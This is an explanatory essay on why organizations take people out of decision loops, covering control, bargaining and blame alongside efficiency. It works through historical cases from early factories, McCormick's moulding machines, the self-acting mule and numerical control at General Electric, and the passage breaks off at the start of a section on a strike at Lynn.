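# Why organizations remove humans from decisions: control, bargaining power and blame as well as efficiency

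## Decision loops, control and efficiency: the terms and the question

Organizations have been handing decisions from people to machines and fixed procedures since the first factories. They usually give efficiency as the reason, saying that the machine is faster, cheaper or more accurate. Historians, economists and sociologists of work have found that some employers also wanted control over how people worked, staff who could not bargain, or somebody or something else to blame.

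A decision loop is the sequence in which information comes in, someone or something makes a decision and carries it out, and the result informs the next decision. When a bank receives an application for a personal loan, the information is the applicant's income, debts and repayment record. The bank lends or refuses. If it lends, it later learns whether the borrower repaid, and that changes how it treats similar applicants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates four steps that people often treat as one: prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A credit model that puts the chance of default at 8 per cent has made a prediction. Advice to refuse is a recommendation, the refusal is a decision, and sending the applicant the refusal letter is execution. A bank can automate any one of these steps and leave the others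 to people.

With a human in the loop, a loan officer reads the file and the model's score and must approve the loan before it is paid out. With a human on the loop, the software approves and refuses loans by itself while an officer watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, no person takes part in individual decisions, although people chose the model and set the cut-off score. The same terms apply when a social media company takes down a post. A moderator may have to confirm the removal, may only be able to reverse it, or may never see the post.

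As a bank moves from approval by officers to fully automatic lending, the officers lose discretion, which is a worker's recognized freedom to decide a case by their own judgement. Job titles are a poor guide to how much discretion remains. An officer who has to approve two hundred files an hour provides only nominal oversight, meaning that they approve the files in name only.

### Efficiency, profit and control

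Suppose ten loan officers decide a thousand applications a week. New software then lets the same ten, working the same hours and no harder, decide fifteen hundred with no more bad loans. This is an efficiency gain, which means more or better output from the same resources.

If the software leaves output at a thousand but makes the officers easy to replace, and they accept a pay cut of a fifth, the bank's profit rises only because money has moved from the staff to the owners. If output, pay and costs all stay the same, but head office can now tighten its lending rules overnight without persuading ten experienced people that the change is sensible, head office has gained more control.

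One piece of software can bring all three at once, so the accounts seldom show which one the bank wanted. Gains from harder work are difficult to classify. If the officers get through fifteen hundred files because a monitor now counts their pauses, output per hour has risen, but so has their effort, which output per hour doesn't measure.

Five motives other than efficiency can lead an organization to take people out of a loop:

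- The control motive is the wish of managers to decide how people do their work without depending on those people's skill or consent. A lender moves the judgement of risk out of its branches and into a model that only head office can alter.
- The bargaining motive is the wish to weaken workers' ability to obtain higher pay or better conditions. An employer buys machines that untrained staff can run during a strike.
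- The uniformity motive is a head office's wish that like cases get like answers, whoever handles them. Two applicants with the same income and debts get the same reply in two different towns.
- Blame shifting means handing a decision to another person or a machine so that fewer people hold the organization or its managers responsible. A platform takes down a politician's post and attributes the removal to its automatic filter.
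- Signalling means adopting a technology to impress investors, rivals or superiors, whatever it does for output. A company announces an AI lending desk the week before it reports its results, because its competitors have one.

Control and efficiency overlap. A single scorecard makes a bank's decisions uniform and also takes discretion away from its branches. Customers may welcome that, since discretion allows favouritism.

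### Marglin, Landes and the early factory

Much of the modern argument goes back to *What Do Bosses Do?*, an article about the Industrial Revolution by the economist Stephen Marglin (1974). Marglin held that the factory's hierarchy arose to give owners control over production, and that technical superiority had little to do with it. Under the earlier "putting-out" system, a merchant delivered wool or cotton to families who spun or wove it at home. The merchant controlled the product, but the family decided when to work and how hard.

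Historians usually explained the end of this arrangement by the arrival of machines that needed more power than a cottage could supply. In *The Origins and Functions of Hierarchy in Capitalist Production*, an abridged reprint of the article, Marglin found a hidden assumption in that explanation. The factory must have been cheaper because it won in the market, and historians assumed that it was therefore technically better. That doesn't follow if the factory was cheaper because people in it worked longer or kept less for themselves.

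Marglin had two mechanisms in mind: control over working hours and the prevention of embezzlement. When wages rose, home workers took part of the gain as free time, which made it hard for merchants to fill their orders. To help merchants, Parliament required domestic woollen workers in 1749 to return finished work within twenty-one days, and in 1777 it cut the limit to eight. Factory workers had to keep the owner's hours or not work there at all. Home workers could also hold back material, or wet the wool so that it weighed more. A letter to the *Blackburn Mail* in 1824 claimed that embezzlement affected at least a sixth of cotton production. Factory supervision stopped this, which by Marglin's reckoning moved income from workers to owners without changing output per unit of labour.

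Marglin's best evidence comes from cases where the machinery was not new. Well into the nineteenth century, wool spinners in factories used the same spinning jenny as those in cottages. Benjamin Gott, a large Yorkshire manufacturer, ran his spinning and weaving rooms without power for a quarter of a century and apparently made a satisfactory profit. In cotton, John Wyatt and Lewis Paul had a spinning machine some thirty years before Richard Arkwright's, and the historian Paul Mantoux thought the two machines differed only in details. Wyatt and Paul failed, and Andrew Ure, a nineteenth-century champion of factories, attributed Arkwright's success to his code of factory discipline. This makes it likely that supervision could pay for itself. It is less clear how much of the factory's success supervision explains, because Marglin had no estimate of how common unpowered workshops were, and a history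 of cotton weaving that he quotes describes handloom sheds as never the predominant form.

The historian David Landes replied in *What Do Bosses Really Do?* He granted that employers wanted discipline, but denied that this was enough for factories to beat cottage industry. Cottage industry was very cheap to run, and he thought only engines and powered machines gave factories a large enough cost advantage. *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up* (Berg, 1988) weighed the two arguments against each other.

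Berg argues that Marglin looks at the factory and neglects the machine, which was itself a means of control and which many workers saw as the real threat. She also faults Landes for treating the machine's form as given. The water frame that Arkwright patented in 1769 was small and turned by a handle, and could have been used in cottages as the jenny was. But Arkwright's partnership licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, which made economic sense only in a water-powered mill. Berg cites the suggestion that the aim was to stop people from copying the machine at home. If so, the water frame needed a factory partly because of how it was licensed.

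Economists instead asked Marglin why, if bosses added nothing, workers did not set up for themselves or hire the capital. He answered that each household made only one component and could sell it only to the few merchants who dominated the district. He argued that merchants also kept households dependent through debt and advances on wages. Berg argues, as Marglin did not, that merchants had better access to credit than households did, and that by controlling credit they could control where a household sold its work.

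She also sets out a third account, by the economist Oliver Williamson, in which the factory saved on transport and inventory and made quality easier to check. In this account, as in Marglin's, organization matters more than machinery, but the savings are real and not a transfer from one side to the other. This blurs the line between efficiency and control, since an overseer who catches bad yarn early is both exercising control and saving resources.

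Later data count against the strongest reading of Marglin, that management only divides the product and never adds to it. In *Do Bosses Matter?*, the economist Peter Klein (2012), who sides with Landes, points to work by Edward Lazear, Kathryn Shaw and Christopher Stanton, who found that supervisors had substantial effects on their workers' productivity. Data on modern supervisors cannot explain why mills replaced cottages around 1800, and some of the extra output may have come from extra effort, but the finding is still hard to reconcile with the idea that supervision only redistributes. In *Knowledge and Power*, Marglin (1984) had already given a version that is much easier to defend, in which the capitalist division of labour owed more to the control it gave owners than to efficiency gains that everyone shared.

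### Braverman on planning and execution

Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, also published in 1974, extended the argument to the twentieth century. *From Labor Process Theory to Critical Management Studies* (Hassard, Hogan and Rowlinson, 2001) summarizes his thesis as a steady separation of conception from execution, in which an ever smaller group plans the work and most people carry it out. Braverman's model case was the "scientific management" of Frederick Taylor, who wanted managers to measure each job and prescribe how to do it in order to end "systematic soldiering", his term for deliberate slow working. In terms of the loop, the worker still executes the decision but no longer makes it, like a loan officer who types in the applicant's details and reads out the computer's decision.

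The main criticism is that managers often want workers to use their discretion. In *The changing practice and sociological study of management control*, Roper traces a rival school, Elton Mayo's "human relations" approach, to the late 1920s. It held that work goes better when managers make use of workers' discretion. Braverman dismissed its practitioners as a "maintenance crew for the human machinery". The sociologist Michael Burawoy took the matter more seriously. In his 1979 study of American manufacturing, managers got cooperation partly by winning consent and partly by going along with the small games workers played to get through the day. Roper also reports Stephen Barley and Gideon Kunda's finding that management doctrine has alternated since the nineteenth century between control by rational measures and control by persuasion.

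In *The forces of production, lean production and management*, Vidal reports on 31 manufacturing firms in Wisconsin, Michigan and Illinois. He expected to find what Braverman described, but the managers were generally not preoccupied with controlling labour or speeding it up. Many were training workers on several machines and involving them in decisions about production. The manager of one unionized plant, which made hydraulic presses, signed an agreement to share decisions with the union. Only one of the 52 workers Vidal interviewed at supplier factories complained of work intensification. Bob Carter, a defender of Braverman, objected that the sample was small and that Vidal had not explained how he chose it. Vidal's explanation is that firms competing on quality and flexibility need their workers' judgement. He still regards deskilling as the dominant tendency, so his findings limit Braverman's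 thesis without overturning it, and suggest that although managers commonly want control, we can't assume this of a particular firm.

Braverman's readers now apply his thesis to management by algorithm. *Introduction* (Anderson, Ling and Brophy, 2026), which opens a journal issue marking the fiftieth anniversary of Braverman's book, describes one extension he did not foresee. Satomi Mikamoto's article on food manufacturing in Japan considers AI software that plans production, in which case managers no longer do the conception either.

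### Control as a means to profit

The historian David Noble (1979) argued that explaining automation by profit alone hides the difference between a machine that directly raises output per hour and one that raises it only by reducing workers' resistance or their habit of holding back. He made this argument in a footnote to *Social choice in machine design*, a study of how American firms automated their machine tools. He was answering the objection that control is not a separate motive, since managers want it because it makes money, and profit alone is the simpler explanation. Nobody can tell the two kinds of machine apart from a balance sheet. Noble added that, by the same standard, the second kind is hard to distinguish from a gun used by company agents to break a union.

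This shows why the distinction matters. A more productive machine gives a society more goods for the same effort, whereas one that merely weakens resistance gets more effort out of people or leaves them a smaller share. Noble's footnote does not establish that managers value control for its own sake, but that proof is usually unnecessary, because control can be a means to profit and still be distinct from efficiency. The bolder claim, that managers will give up profit for control, needs its own evidence. Noble thought the ideology of control was easiest to see where ample government money gave firms less reason to watch their costs.

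### Five tests of motive

Accounts do not reveal motive, so an outsider has to infer it from conduct, and five questions help. Any of them can have a suspicious-looking answer even when a firm cares only about efficiency, so a case is strong when several answers agree and no single innocent explanation covers them all.

If an organization rejected an option that kept the human, performed about as well and cost about the same, efficiency does not explain the choice. It is hard to know whether the option would have worked, though, because a method that nobody adopted has no record at full scale. The rejection also doesn't identify the motive. Arkwright's preference for large mills over cottage machines looks like a wish to control labour, but a wish to protect his patent would also explain it.

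When a machine arrives soon after a strike, a union vote or a quarrel over pay, the timing raises the suspicion that it was bought to weaken workers, but does not prove it. A dispute can make labour more expensive or less reliable, so a manager with no wish to weaken anyone may find a machine worth buying that was not worth buying the year before. Large purchases also take so long to plan that the decision may be older than the dispute.

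If an organization keeps a policy after errors rise or the promised savings fail to appear, it may be getting something other than efficiency from it. It may also be reluctant to write off money already spent, or be waiting for the technology to improve. Sometimes it does not know how badly the policy is working. Noble observed that firms rarely check whether new equipment has justified its purchase.

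Decision-makers' letters and internal messages deserve more weight than press releases, since the writer has less need to please the public. Edward Cave, who backed Wyatt and Paul's spinning machine, complained in a letter to Paul that half his people had not come to work, and that he disliked the prospect of having "to put myself in the power of such people". Cave expresses the control motive unusually plainly, but he is also making an ordinary complaint about absent staff, and readers cannot tell which mattered more to him. Such complaints are harder still to interpret in a large organization, where the manager who makes them may not be the one who decides.

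An organization's choice of which people to remove can be evidence of its motive. An employer interested only in efficiency should automate the tasks that machines do best for the money. If union organizers go first, or the staff best placed to refuse an instruction, while people elsewhere in the firm keep doing the same work, the bargaining and control motives fit better. But a unionized site may be the largest or the most expensive. Replacing well-paid staff also saves more, even for an employer with no quarrel with them, and part of the saving may be rent, the part of a wage that exceeds what the worker could earn or produce in the next best job.

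## Machines bought to break strikes in the nineteenth century

In the spring of 1885, eighty-four iron moulders began a strike that shut the McCormick reaper works in Chicago. They had a union and earned about $18 a week, while a labourer in the same foundry earned $1.25 a day. The company soon bought machines to do their work, perhaps to save on wages, to get rid of the union, or both. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, by the political theorist Langdon Winner (1986), made the purchase famous as a case of automation aimed at a union.

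### McCormick's moulding machines

A moulder packs damp sand around a wooden pattern in a box, then lifts the pattern out to leave a hollow for the molten iron. If he packs the sand too loosely, the hollow loses its shape, and if he packs it too hard, trapped gas fills the casting with holes. He decides how hard to pack by hand and eye, and adjusts after seeing each casting. A pneumatic moulding machine packed the sand with compressed air, and McCormick's managers could put unskilled labourers on it.

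In January 1885 the company cut piece rates by 15 per cent. In *Victory in the McCormick's Strike*, Albert Parsons (1885) printed an interview with a strike committee member, who said that the moulders walked out when the company broke a promise to restore the old rates in March. Their foreman had twenty-one non-union men brought in by tugboat at night, and the company fed, lodged and armed them inside the works. In April the rest of the workforce, some 1,600 people in all, joined the strike. Guards from the Pinkerton detective agency fired on a crowd, and within days the company gave in. Parsons edited an anarchist newspaper and wanted the strikers to win, so his account of the fighting needs caution. The outcome is not in doubt, since MDWiki's *Cyrus Hall McCormick II* also reports that the strikers forced the company to reverse the cut.

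Cyrus McCormick II, who had taken over from his father the year before, then put moulding machines into the foundry at an estimated cost of $500,000. Winner took the story from the labour historian Robert Ozanne's *A Century of Labor-Management Relations at McCormick and International Harvester* (1967). In this account McCormick saw the machines as a way to "weed out the bad element among the men", by which Winner understands the skilled workers who had organized the union. The machines were new and largely untested, and they made worse castings than the moulders had, at a higher cost. The company gave them up after three years, by which time the union was gone.

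The price seems too high to be explained by savings on wages alone. By the striker's figures, the moulders together earned about $79,000 a year. Even if the machines had replaced all of them and the new operators had worked for nothing, the company would have needed more than six years to recover its money. This calculation is rough because both figures are estimates and the company may have expected the machines to raise output. It also leaves out the cost of strikes. The foundry made the iron parts for the reapers, so a few dozen men could stop the whole factory. A manager might well pay extra for a foundry that never stopped, and consider that efficient. But the foundry had stopped because the moulders could bargain, so in this case making production reliable largely meant weakening the moulders.

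The timing, McCormick's remark and the choice of moulders all fit the bargaining motive. The bad castings are weaker evidence than they seem. Winner uses them to show that employers will sometimes sacrifice savings to dominate workers, but nobody could be sure in 1885 how the castings would turn out, so McCormick may have hoped both to beat the union and to save money. The three years of use are also weak evidence, because abandoning the machines sooner would have meant writing off half a million dollars.

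Historians since Ozanne have mostly added background to the story rather than disputed it. The sociologist Bernward Joerges attacked Winner's essay in 1999, but over its other famous example, the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. However, Winner's retelling adds no independent evidence to Ozanne's account, and one later history makes the timing less suspicious. Austin Weber's *The McCormick Works* (2023) quotes David Hounshell, a historian of American manufacturing, on the changes that began at the works in 1880. Lewis Wilkinson, an engineer who had worked at the Colt gun factory, introduced gauges, standard parts and jigs, which are guides that hold a part or tool in place. Hounshell found that between 1880 and 1894 the company "gained increasing control of work processes from skilled workmen". Managers were therefore replacing craft methods five years before the moulders' strike,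 and might have mechanized the foundry anyway. The strike still helps to explain why they mechanized it when they did, with a machine that hardly anyone had tried.

Moulding machines later proved profitable. Margaret Stecker (1918), in *The Founders, the Molders, and the Molding Machine*, described foundry owners who ran later machines successfully with unskilled labour. Thomas Kennedy (1911), a socialist on the moulders' side, thought in *Banishing Skill from the Foundry* that the moulders' hostility had held the machines back, but that they had become ever more profitable to install. The moulders' union eventually let machine operators join. Howell John Harris (2000), in *The Rocky Road to Mass Production*, found that mechanization had only slow and limited effects on American foundries between 1890 and 1940. Still, a manager who believed in moulding machines in the 1880s was early rather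 than foolish. The case also gives only limited support to Winner's thesis that machines can embody power, because other owners used much the same kind of machine to make money. The politics lay mostly in McCormick's decision to buy it when he did.

It is harder to say how much the machines contributed to the union's defeat. In 1885 the company had needed trained moulders as strike-breakers, and twenty-one were not enough. Once labourers could make the moulds, even badly, another walkout was less of a threat. But McCormick also locked the union out in February 1886 and hired non-union workers in its place, according to Octane Press' *The Haymarket Affair*. On 3 May police shot into a crowd of strikers outside the works. The next evening someone threw a bomb at a protest meeting in Haymarket Square, and the authorities cracked down on the labour movement across the city. The moulders might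 have lost even without the new machines. Fifty years later, however, the company's plants became strongholds of an unusually radical union, the United Farm Equipment Workers, as Spectre's *What Happened at Harvester?* recounts.

### The self-acting mule

Sixty years before McCormick, cotton manufacturers in Lancashire and the neighbouring towns commissioned a machine to gain power over their spinners. The machine worked and spun good yarn for more than a century, but the spinners kept much of what the owners had hoped to take from them.

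The men worked the spinning mule, whose carriage of several hundred spindles rolled out and back. On the way out, it stretched and twisted the loose cotton into yarn. It then stopped, and the spindles turned backwards briefly to free the thread coiled around their tips. On the way in, the spindles wound the new yarn on to cone-shaped packages called cops. By the 1820s an engine drove the outward run, but the spinner did the rest by hand. With one hand he turned the wheel that drove the spindles, and with the other he lowered a wire that guided the yarn on to the cop. The spindles had to turn faster at the narrow end of the cone than at the wide end, and the right speeds changed as the cop grew. Winding too fast snapped the yarn, and winding too slowly left it slack and tangled. This took years to learn, and one spinner who stopped work left hundreds of spindles idle.

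Parliament made trade unions legal in 1824 by repealing the Combination Acts, and a strike of mule spinners followed in 1824–25. Jens Aurich and Jeremiah Dittmar (2023), in *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution*, report that mill owners facing the strike hired Richard Roberts, a Manchester engineer, to build a mule that could do the spinner's part by itself. According to Samuel Smiles, the Victorian biographer of engineers, they had to ask him more than once. Roberts took out patents in 1825 and 1830. The second solved the problem of winding the yarn with a "quadrant", a pivoting arm shaped like a quarter of a wheel. A chain ran from the arm to the spindles and changed their speed as the carriage came in. As the cop (the package of wound yarn) grew, the point where the chain met the arm moved outwards, which changed the pattern of speeds from one run to the next.

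The motive is unusually clear in this case. The owners asked Roberts for this machine during a strike, and Aurich and Dittmar find no rise in spinners' wages in the years before it. The owners may still have thought wages were too high, but a sudden increase does not explain why they acted when they did.

Andrew Ure, whose praise of Arkwright's factory discipline Marglin had used as evidence, called the self-acting mule a creation "destined to restore order among the industrious classes" in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835). He thought that machinery tended to replace men with women and children, and trained workers with ordinary labourers. He expected the mule to let mills discharge most of their male spinners and keep the adolescents and children, and he cited a mill owner near Stockport who expected to save £50 a week by doing without nearly forty men. Ure wrote only a few years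 after the machine became practical, so his book is good evidence of what owners hoped for but poor evidence of what they got. Karl Marx later drew on Ure when he described machinery as a weapon against strikes.

In *Industrial Relations and Technical Change* (1979), the economist William Lazonick checked the prediction against the mills' later history. Lancashire mills continued to put adult men, now called minders, in charge of the mules. The minders kept much of the old spinners' authority for decades, and up to the First World War they were among the best-paid workers in the industry.

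They managed it largely through their assistants. A minder usually ran a pair of mules with a "big piecer" and a "little piecer", who joined broken threads and cleaned the machine. The mill paid the minder by the amount of yarn, and he paid the piecers a fixed wage out of his earnings. He therefore earned more when they helped to produce more, and he kept them hard at work. This suited the owners. Roberts had mechanized the winding, but the piecers still needed managing, and the owners would otherwise have had to hire overseers to do it.

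Lazonick's other explanation is competition among the owners. Lancashire had many spinning firms, and one that closed for months to fight its minders could lose its customers to a competitor. The minders also built strong unions, which negotiated printed lists of piece rates for whole districts. Many big piecers were adults who could have run the mules themselves but waited years for a vacancy. They would presumably have taken the job for less than the list rate, so part of a minder's pay was economic rent.

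The historian Mary Freifeld argued in 1986 that Lazonick had underestimated the importance of skill. She held that the self-acting mule was less automatic than its name suggested, and that minders still had to adjust it constantly to produce sound yarn. If she is right, the men kept their jobs partly because running the mule still involved decisions that only they could make. Lazonick thought they kept them mainly because they were useful as supervisors and hard to dislodge. Both explanations may be true, and Ure's forecast was wrong under either one.

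The owners still benefited, because the machine, or the threat of it, lowered spinners' pay even though it did not remove them. Aurich and Dittmar show that the new mules brought lower-paid jobs and that pay on the old hand-worked mules fell after the invention.

The two cases show that how well a machine works and how much it weakens a union are separate matters, which Ure ran together. McCormick's union lost even though his machines made bad castings, while the spinners organized around Roberts's machine, which worked well. American machinists later did much the same, keeping practical control of tools that managers had bought to take it away. Because an employer may buy a machine for control and fail to get it, intention and effect need separate evidence. A remark like McCormick's, or a request made in the middle of a strike, is evidence of what the employer wanted. Evidence of what the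 employer got has to come from later wages, the union's fortunes and who was directing the work ten or twenty years on.

### How often strikes led to inventions

In *Industrial conflict as a source of technical innovation* (1982), the economic historian Kristine Bruland traced the self-acting mule, wool-combing machinery and calico-printing machinery to labour disputes. She argued that conflict made owners keen to save labour in general and also led inventors to mechanize the particular task whose workers could bring everybody else's work to a stop.

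These three cases show that this happened, but not how common it was. They also show that economists who look only at wages and demand will miss some of the reasons for an invention. Bruland picked inventions that had followed disputes, so the sample leaves out strikes that produced no machine and machines that appeared in years without disputes. The engineer William Fairbairn wrote that when his boilermakers struck in 1837 he "determined to do without them", and he developed a riveting machine, but adding more cases chosen this way would leave the same gaps.

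Aurich and Dittmar compared more than 500 strike reports in *The Times* from 1790 to 1849 with English patents, by industry and year. Each additional strike report was associated with 1.2 per cent more patents in the same industry, and with 2.3 per cent more in textiles. After unions became legal, the association in textiles strengthened by a further 7.6 per cent per report. The result hardly changed when they allowed for wages and output, which matters because strikes may be more common in good years, when inventions are also more profitable. Patents also rose with the strikes rather than before them, which makes it less likely that workers were striking against machines already being developed.

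This is much better evidence than a handful of stories, but it has gaps. *The Times* reported the strikes its readers cared about and missed many others. A patent shows that someone invented a machine, but is little evidence that any mill owner bought it. The link was strong for good patents but absent among the top 5 per cent, so the self-acting mule may be unusual as both a response to a strike and one of the great inventions of its time.

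The draft also partly supports Ure's claim that machinery would favour cheaper and more obedient labour. After 1824, textile patents shifted towards tasks whose workers had no union, and the pay of women and less skilled workers in the mills rose relative to that of skilled men. Ure was therefore roughly right about the direction of change across the industry, though he was wrong about the men who ran the machine he most admired.

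## Numerically controlled machine tools at General Electric

A hundred and twenty years after mill owners asked Richard Roberts for a self-acting mule, American engineers set out to automate the work of machinists, who cut metal parts on lathes and milling machines. They developed one method that copied a skilled machinist's movements and another that used instructions prepared in an office. Industry chose the second. David Noble argued, in his article on machine design and later in his book *Forces of Production* (1984), that managers preferred it partly because they expected it to give them control of the shop floor.

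### What a machinist decides

A lathe turns a piece of metal against a cutting tool, while a milling machine turns the tool and moves the metal past it. On both, the machinist chooses the speed (how fast the metal or the tool turns), the feed (how fast the tool advances through the metal) and the number of cuts, since he can remove the same depth in one heavy pass or several light ones. Cutting fast and deep saves time, but it blunts the tool, bends thin parts and leaves a rough surface. An operator whom Noble quotes wrote, "Drills run. End mills walk. Machines creep." Castings also vary and tools wear, so the machinist keeps adjusting by sight, sound and touch.

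These choices also determine how much the shop produces. A foreman who sees a machine running slowly can't easily tell whether the machinist is protecting the part or holding back. Machinists often held back to make the work last or to stop managers from cutting their pay per piece. Frederick Taylor called this soldiering, and later managers called it pacing. John Dutcher, an engineer at General Electric (GE), recalled that Bethlehem Steel asked for an automatic grinding machine because its operators set their own daily output, at perhaps eight finished rolls.

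### Recording a machinist or writing a program

Car makers already had automatic machines, but each made a single part and paid for itself only if the factory needed that part in huge numbers. Most machine tools produce small batches of many different parts, so an automatic version needed instructions that its owner could easily change. By 1945 engineers had motors that could move a cutting tool precisely in response to electrical signals, but getting the instructions onto a tape was harder.

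With record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Playing the tape back made the machine repeat the movements and cut a copy. With numerical control, a programmer in an office described the part mathematically from the drawing, worked out the tool's path, and wrote it as hundreds or thousands of coded instructions on punched tape. People often discovered mistakes only when they tried the tape on the machine.

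Under record-playback, the machinist made all the decisions about the first part, and in theory the copies required no further decisions. Each new part needed a new recording, so the shop always needed some skilled machinists, and their union could claim that making recordings was machinists' work. Under numerical control, the programmer decided the speed, feed and number of cuts in advance, and the person at the machine was supposed to load the metal and press a button.

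Record-playback would still have taken discretion away from many machinists. Harry Palmer, who supervised GE's work on it, called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists" that would let firms hire cheaper operators for everything else. Both methods would have taken most machinists out of most decisions, but they differed in who would make the remaining ones. The designers of both also wrongly assumed that a good tape needed no skilled person beside it, even though a tape can't detect that a tool has gone blunt.

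### The Schenectady project

GE's project began in Schenectady, New York, in 1946, the year of the biggest strike in the company's history. That January the United Electrical Workers, whose leaders were mostly machinists and toolmakers, shut every GE plant in the country to demand another $2 a day. In March GE settled for 18½ cents an hour, about $1.48 a day, and later acknowledged that the union had won. Lemuel Boulware, the vice-president who took charge of labour relations after the strike, reportedly told managers that employees had come to think they were "in the driver's seat" and that this had to be reversed.

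Later that year two young engineers, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, were looking for uses for electronic devices developed during the war. Holmes had read "Machines Without Men", a *Fortune* article that recommended automatic machines partly because they would never ask for higher wages. The engineers demonstrated record-playback in 1947 but did not tell the union. Noble calls the project secret, and the novelist Kurt Vonnegut, who was a GE publicist at the time, told Noble that the company had wanted no publicity. Vonnegut based his novel *Player Piano* on the machine.

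The timing looks suspicious, as it did at McCormick's foundry, and the strike helps to explain why GE's managers were interested in automation generally. It doesn't explain why they later preferred numerical control, because their experiment produced the method that kept the machinist. Managers treated the experiment as speculative, and Holmes remembered the union's ignorance of it as a minor matter because the machine never left the laboratory. To explain the later preference, Noble relies on how customers and engineers reacted to the demonstrations.

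### Why hardly anyone bought record-playback

GE sold one complete record-playback system, to Giddings and Lewis, a Wisconsin machine-tool builder that needed it for a large milling machine at the aircraft company Lockheed. Giddings and Lewis switched to a form of numerical control before regular production began. *Forces of Production* gives many reasons for this failure that are unrelated to labour.

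The shape of the parts mattered most. The Air Force wanted wing and engine parts that a machine could cut only by moving along four or five axes at once, for example by tilting the tool while sliding it in three directions. A machinist working the controls by hand could not do this, so there was nothing to record. The motors also introduced small errors, both when the machine made the recording and when it played the tape back. GE's system worked to a thousandth of an inch, as accurate as other copying machines on the market, but Harry Ankeney of Giddings and Lewis remembered a "mania for accuracy" among customers, who rejected anything that began with a known loss of accuracy.

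The system was also unfinished. At first the engineers had trouble stopping and restarting a recording without losing synchronization, and they could not play a tape faster than they had recorded it. The system contained about two hundred electronic tubes, which worried factory managers. Recording tied up a machine that could have been making parts. GE showed the system to machine-tool builders, as was its policy, rather than to the small workshops that might have wanted it. By about 1950 the money had run out and the company had moved Holmes to other work; he said thirty years later that "no one wanted" the system.

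Noble concedes that numerical control also seemed likely to save more on the labour of toolmakers and patternmakers, and on the cost of making and storing jigs, fixtures and templates, the guides and patterns that machine shops kept for each part.

He answers that engineers could have solved most of these problems, and that a machinist could do more than 90 per cent of metalworking by hand. Two examples give this some support. In 1958 a small company offered a record-playback system that could replay a tape at four times the recording speed and was accurate to within a thousandth of an inch, but it found few buyers and the company disappeared. The Gisholt Machine Tool Company in Wisconsin designed a system that machinists could program on the shop floor. It took several orders but never delivered a system, because the inventor died, the industry went into a slump, and Giddings and Lewis bought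 the firm. These failures show that record-playback lacked money, but we can't tell from them how well it would have done with more.

Noble mentions in passing that record-playback remained the usual way to instruct industrial robots until about the time he wrote. This counts against the idea that managers were generally averse to machines that recorded and repeated workers' movements, since they used the method where it suited the job.

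### The Air Force as customer

Numerical control had a technical origin. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, needed to cut their difficult curves accurately and thought of using a computer to position the tool. He kept the idea from the union in his factory. In 1949 he persuaded the Air Force to pay for its development, and he subcontracted much of the research to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which demonstrated a working milling machine in 1952.

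Thomas Edwards, who monitored the MIT project for the Air Force, was among those who preferred record-playback. An experienced metalworking engineer, he argued in 1951 that recording would be much cheaper because it needed neither a high-speed computer nor a separate calculation for each thousandth of an inch. His superior, Joseph Columbro, agreed. But the Air Force had already spent heavily on MIT's digital methods, which it also wanted for air defence, and MIT wanted to find uses for its computer. Edwards eventually left in frustration. The dispute was between a practical engineer and an institution committed to computers, and Noble hardly mentions machinists or their unions in his account of it.

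Between 1949 and 1959 the military spent at least $62 million on numerical control. Aircraft companies were slow to take an interest. In 1955 Air Force officials rewrote a large order for older copying machines to specify numerical control, when only about three numerical control systems existed. The Air Force bought or converted 105 machines, put them in contractors' factories, and paid the contractors to learn to use them. Ankeney recalled that no aircraft builder had any confidence in the idea at that point.

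This is a difficulty for Noble's thesis, because managers who badly wanted control over machinists might have been expected to pay for it themselves, and these managers waited until the government paid. The subsidy also meant that record-playback and numerical control never competed for customers spending their own money, so it is impossible to say whether record-playback would have cost less in practice.

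The Air Force had its own reason for wanting programs, close to the uniformity motive. It wanted to send the same tape to any contractor and get the same part back, so that it could move production quickly in a war. It therefore paid for APT (Automatically Programmed Tools), a programming language that the MIT mathematician Douglas Ross began to design in 1956. Earlier programmers had written a separate routine for each kind of surface. APT provided a general framework for moving a tool along up to five axes, and the programmer filled in the details of the part. Separate translation programs then adapted the result to each make of machine.

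APT was so general that it needed a large computer and highly trained programmers. Many aircraft companies already had simpler languages of their own, but their senior managers imposed APT because of Air Force contracts. An industry committee found real advantages in a system for smaller computers but decided not to recommend funding it. In 1971, according to evidence at a Small Business Administration hearing, 95 per cent of small businesses had no numerically controlled machine. At APT's public launch in 1959, Lieutenant General Clarence Irvine of the Air Force said that it would "do away with the services of many technicians and machinists". He presented this as a benefit, although the language had been designed mainly to make tapes interchangeable.

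### What the engineers said about control

Noble's best evidence for the control motive comes from GE's engineers. Earl Troup, whose group linked GE's researchers with its sales staff, told him that under record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist". Numerical control gave that control to management, and Troup asked why management shouldn't have it. Orrin Livingston, the consulting engineer on the project, said managers liked numerical control because they could write down what they wanted without getting their hands dirty or having to "argue". Several people at GE remembered an engineer from a leading machine-tool company saying, after watching a demonstration, that he wanted the machine to do what he said, not what he did.

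Most of these are memories that a historian interested in control recorded some thirty years later. They are still valuable because they agree with one another and the engineers had little to gain from sharing them. Noble also quotes a designer of numerical control systems who wrote at the time that an "unfavorable feature" of manual programming was that it left speeds, feeds and the order of operations to the people at the machine.

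The engineers did not separate control from efficiency. Troup complained that a management dependent on its operators "can't optimize the use of their machines", and he thought machinists recorded too many small adjustments and took too long over a part. A manager who wants to end pacing may want more output, and may get it partly by making people work harder. But when the economist Michael Piore visited eighteen plants in the 1960s, he found that almost all the manufacturing engineers he met distrusted hourly workers. One said that if the costs slightly favoured labour, "I would mechanize anyway". He preferred machines to people even when the firm's costs didn't justify it, although only when the figures were close.

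Noble shows convincingly that many managers and engineers disliked record-playback because it left machinists in charge of the program. He does not show that record-playback would have succeeded if they had felt otherwise. The Air Force's money and the demand for five-axis parts are enough to explain why aircraft companies adopted numerical control. The desire for control matters more in explaining why so few people tried to improve record-playback for simpler work, and why managers who had numerical control so often kept programming away from operators.

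### The strike at Lynn

By the mid-1960s GE had at least as many numerically controlled machines as any other American manufacturer. Many of them cut aircraft engine parts at the River Works in Lynn, Massachusetts, a plant with about ten thousand industrial workers. Managers believed nearly anybody could run the machines, and they put the operators on pay grade R-17, two grades below the men who ran ordinary lathes (R-19) and often made the same parts.

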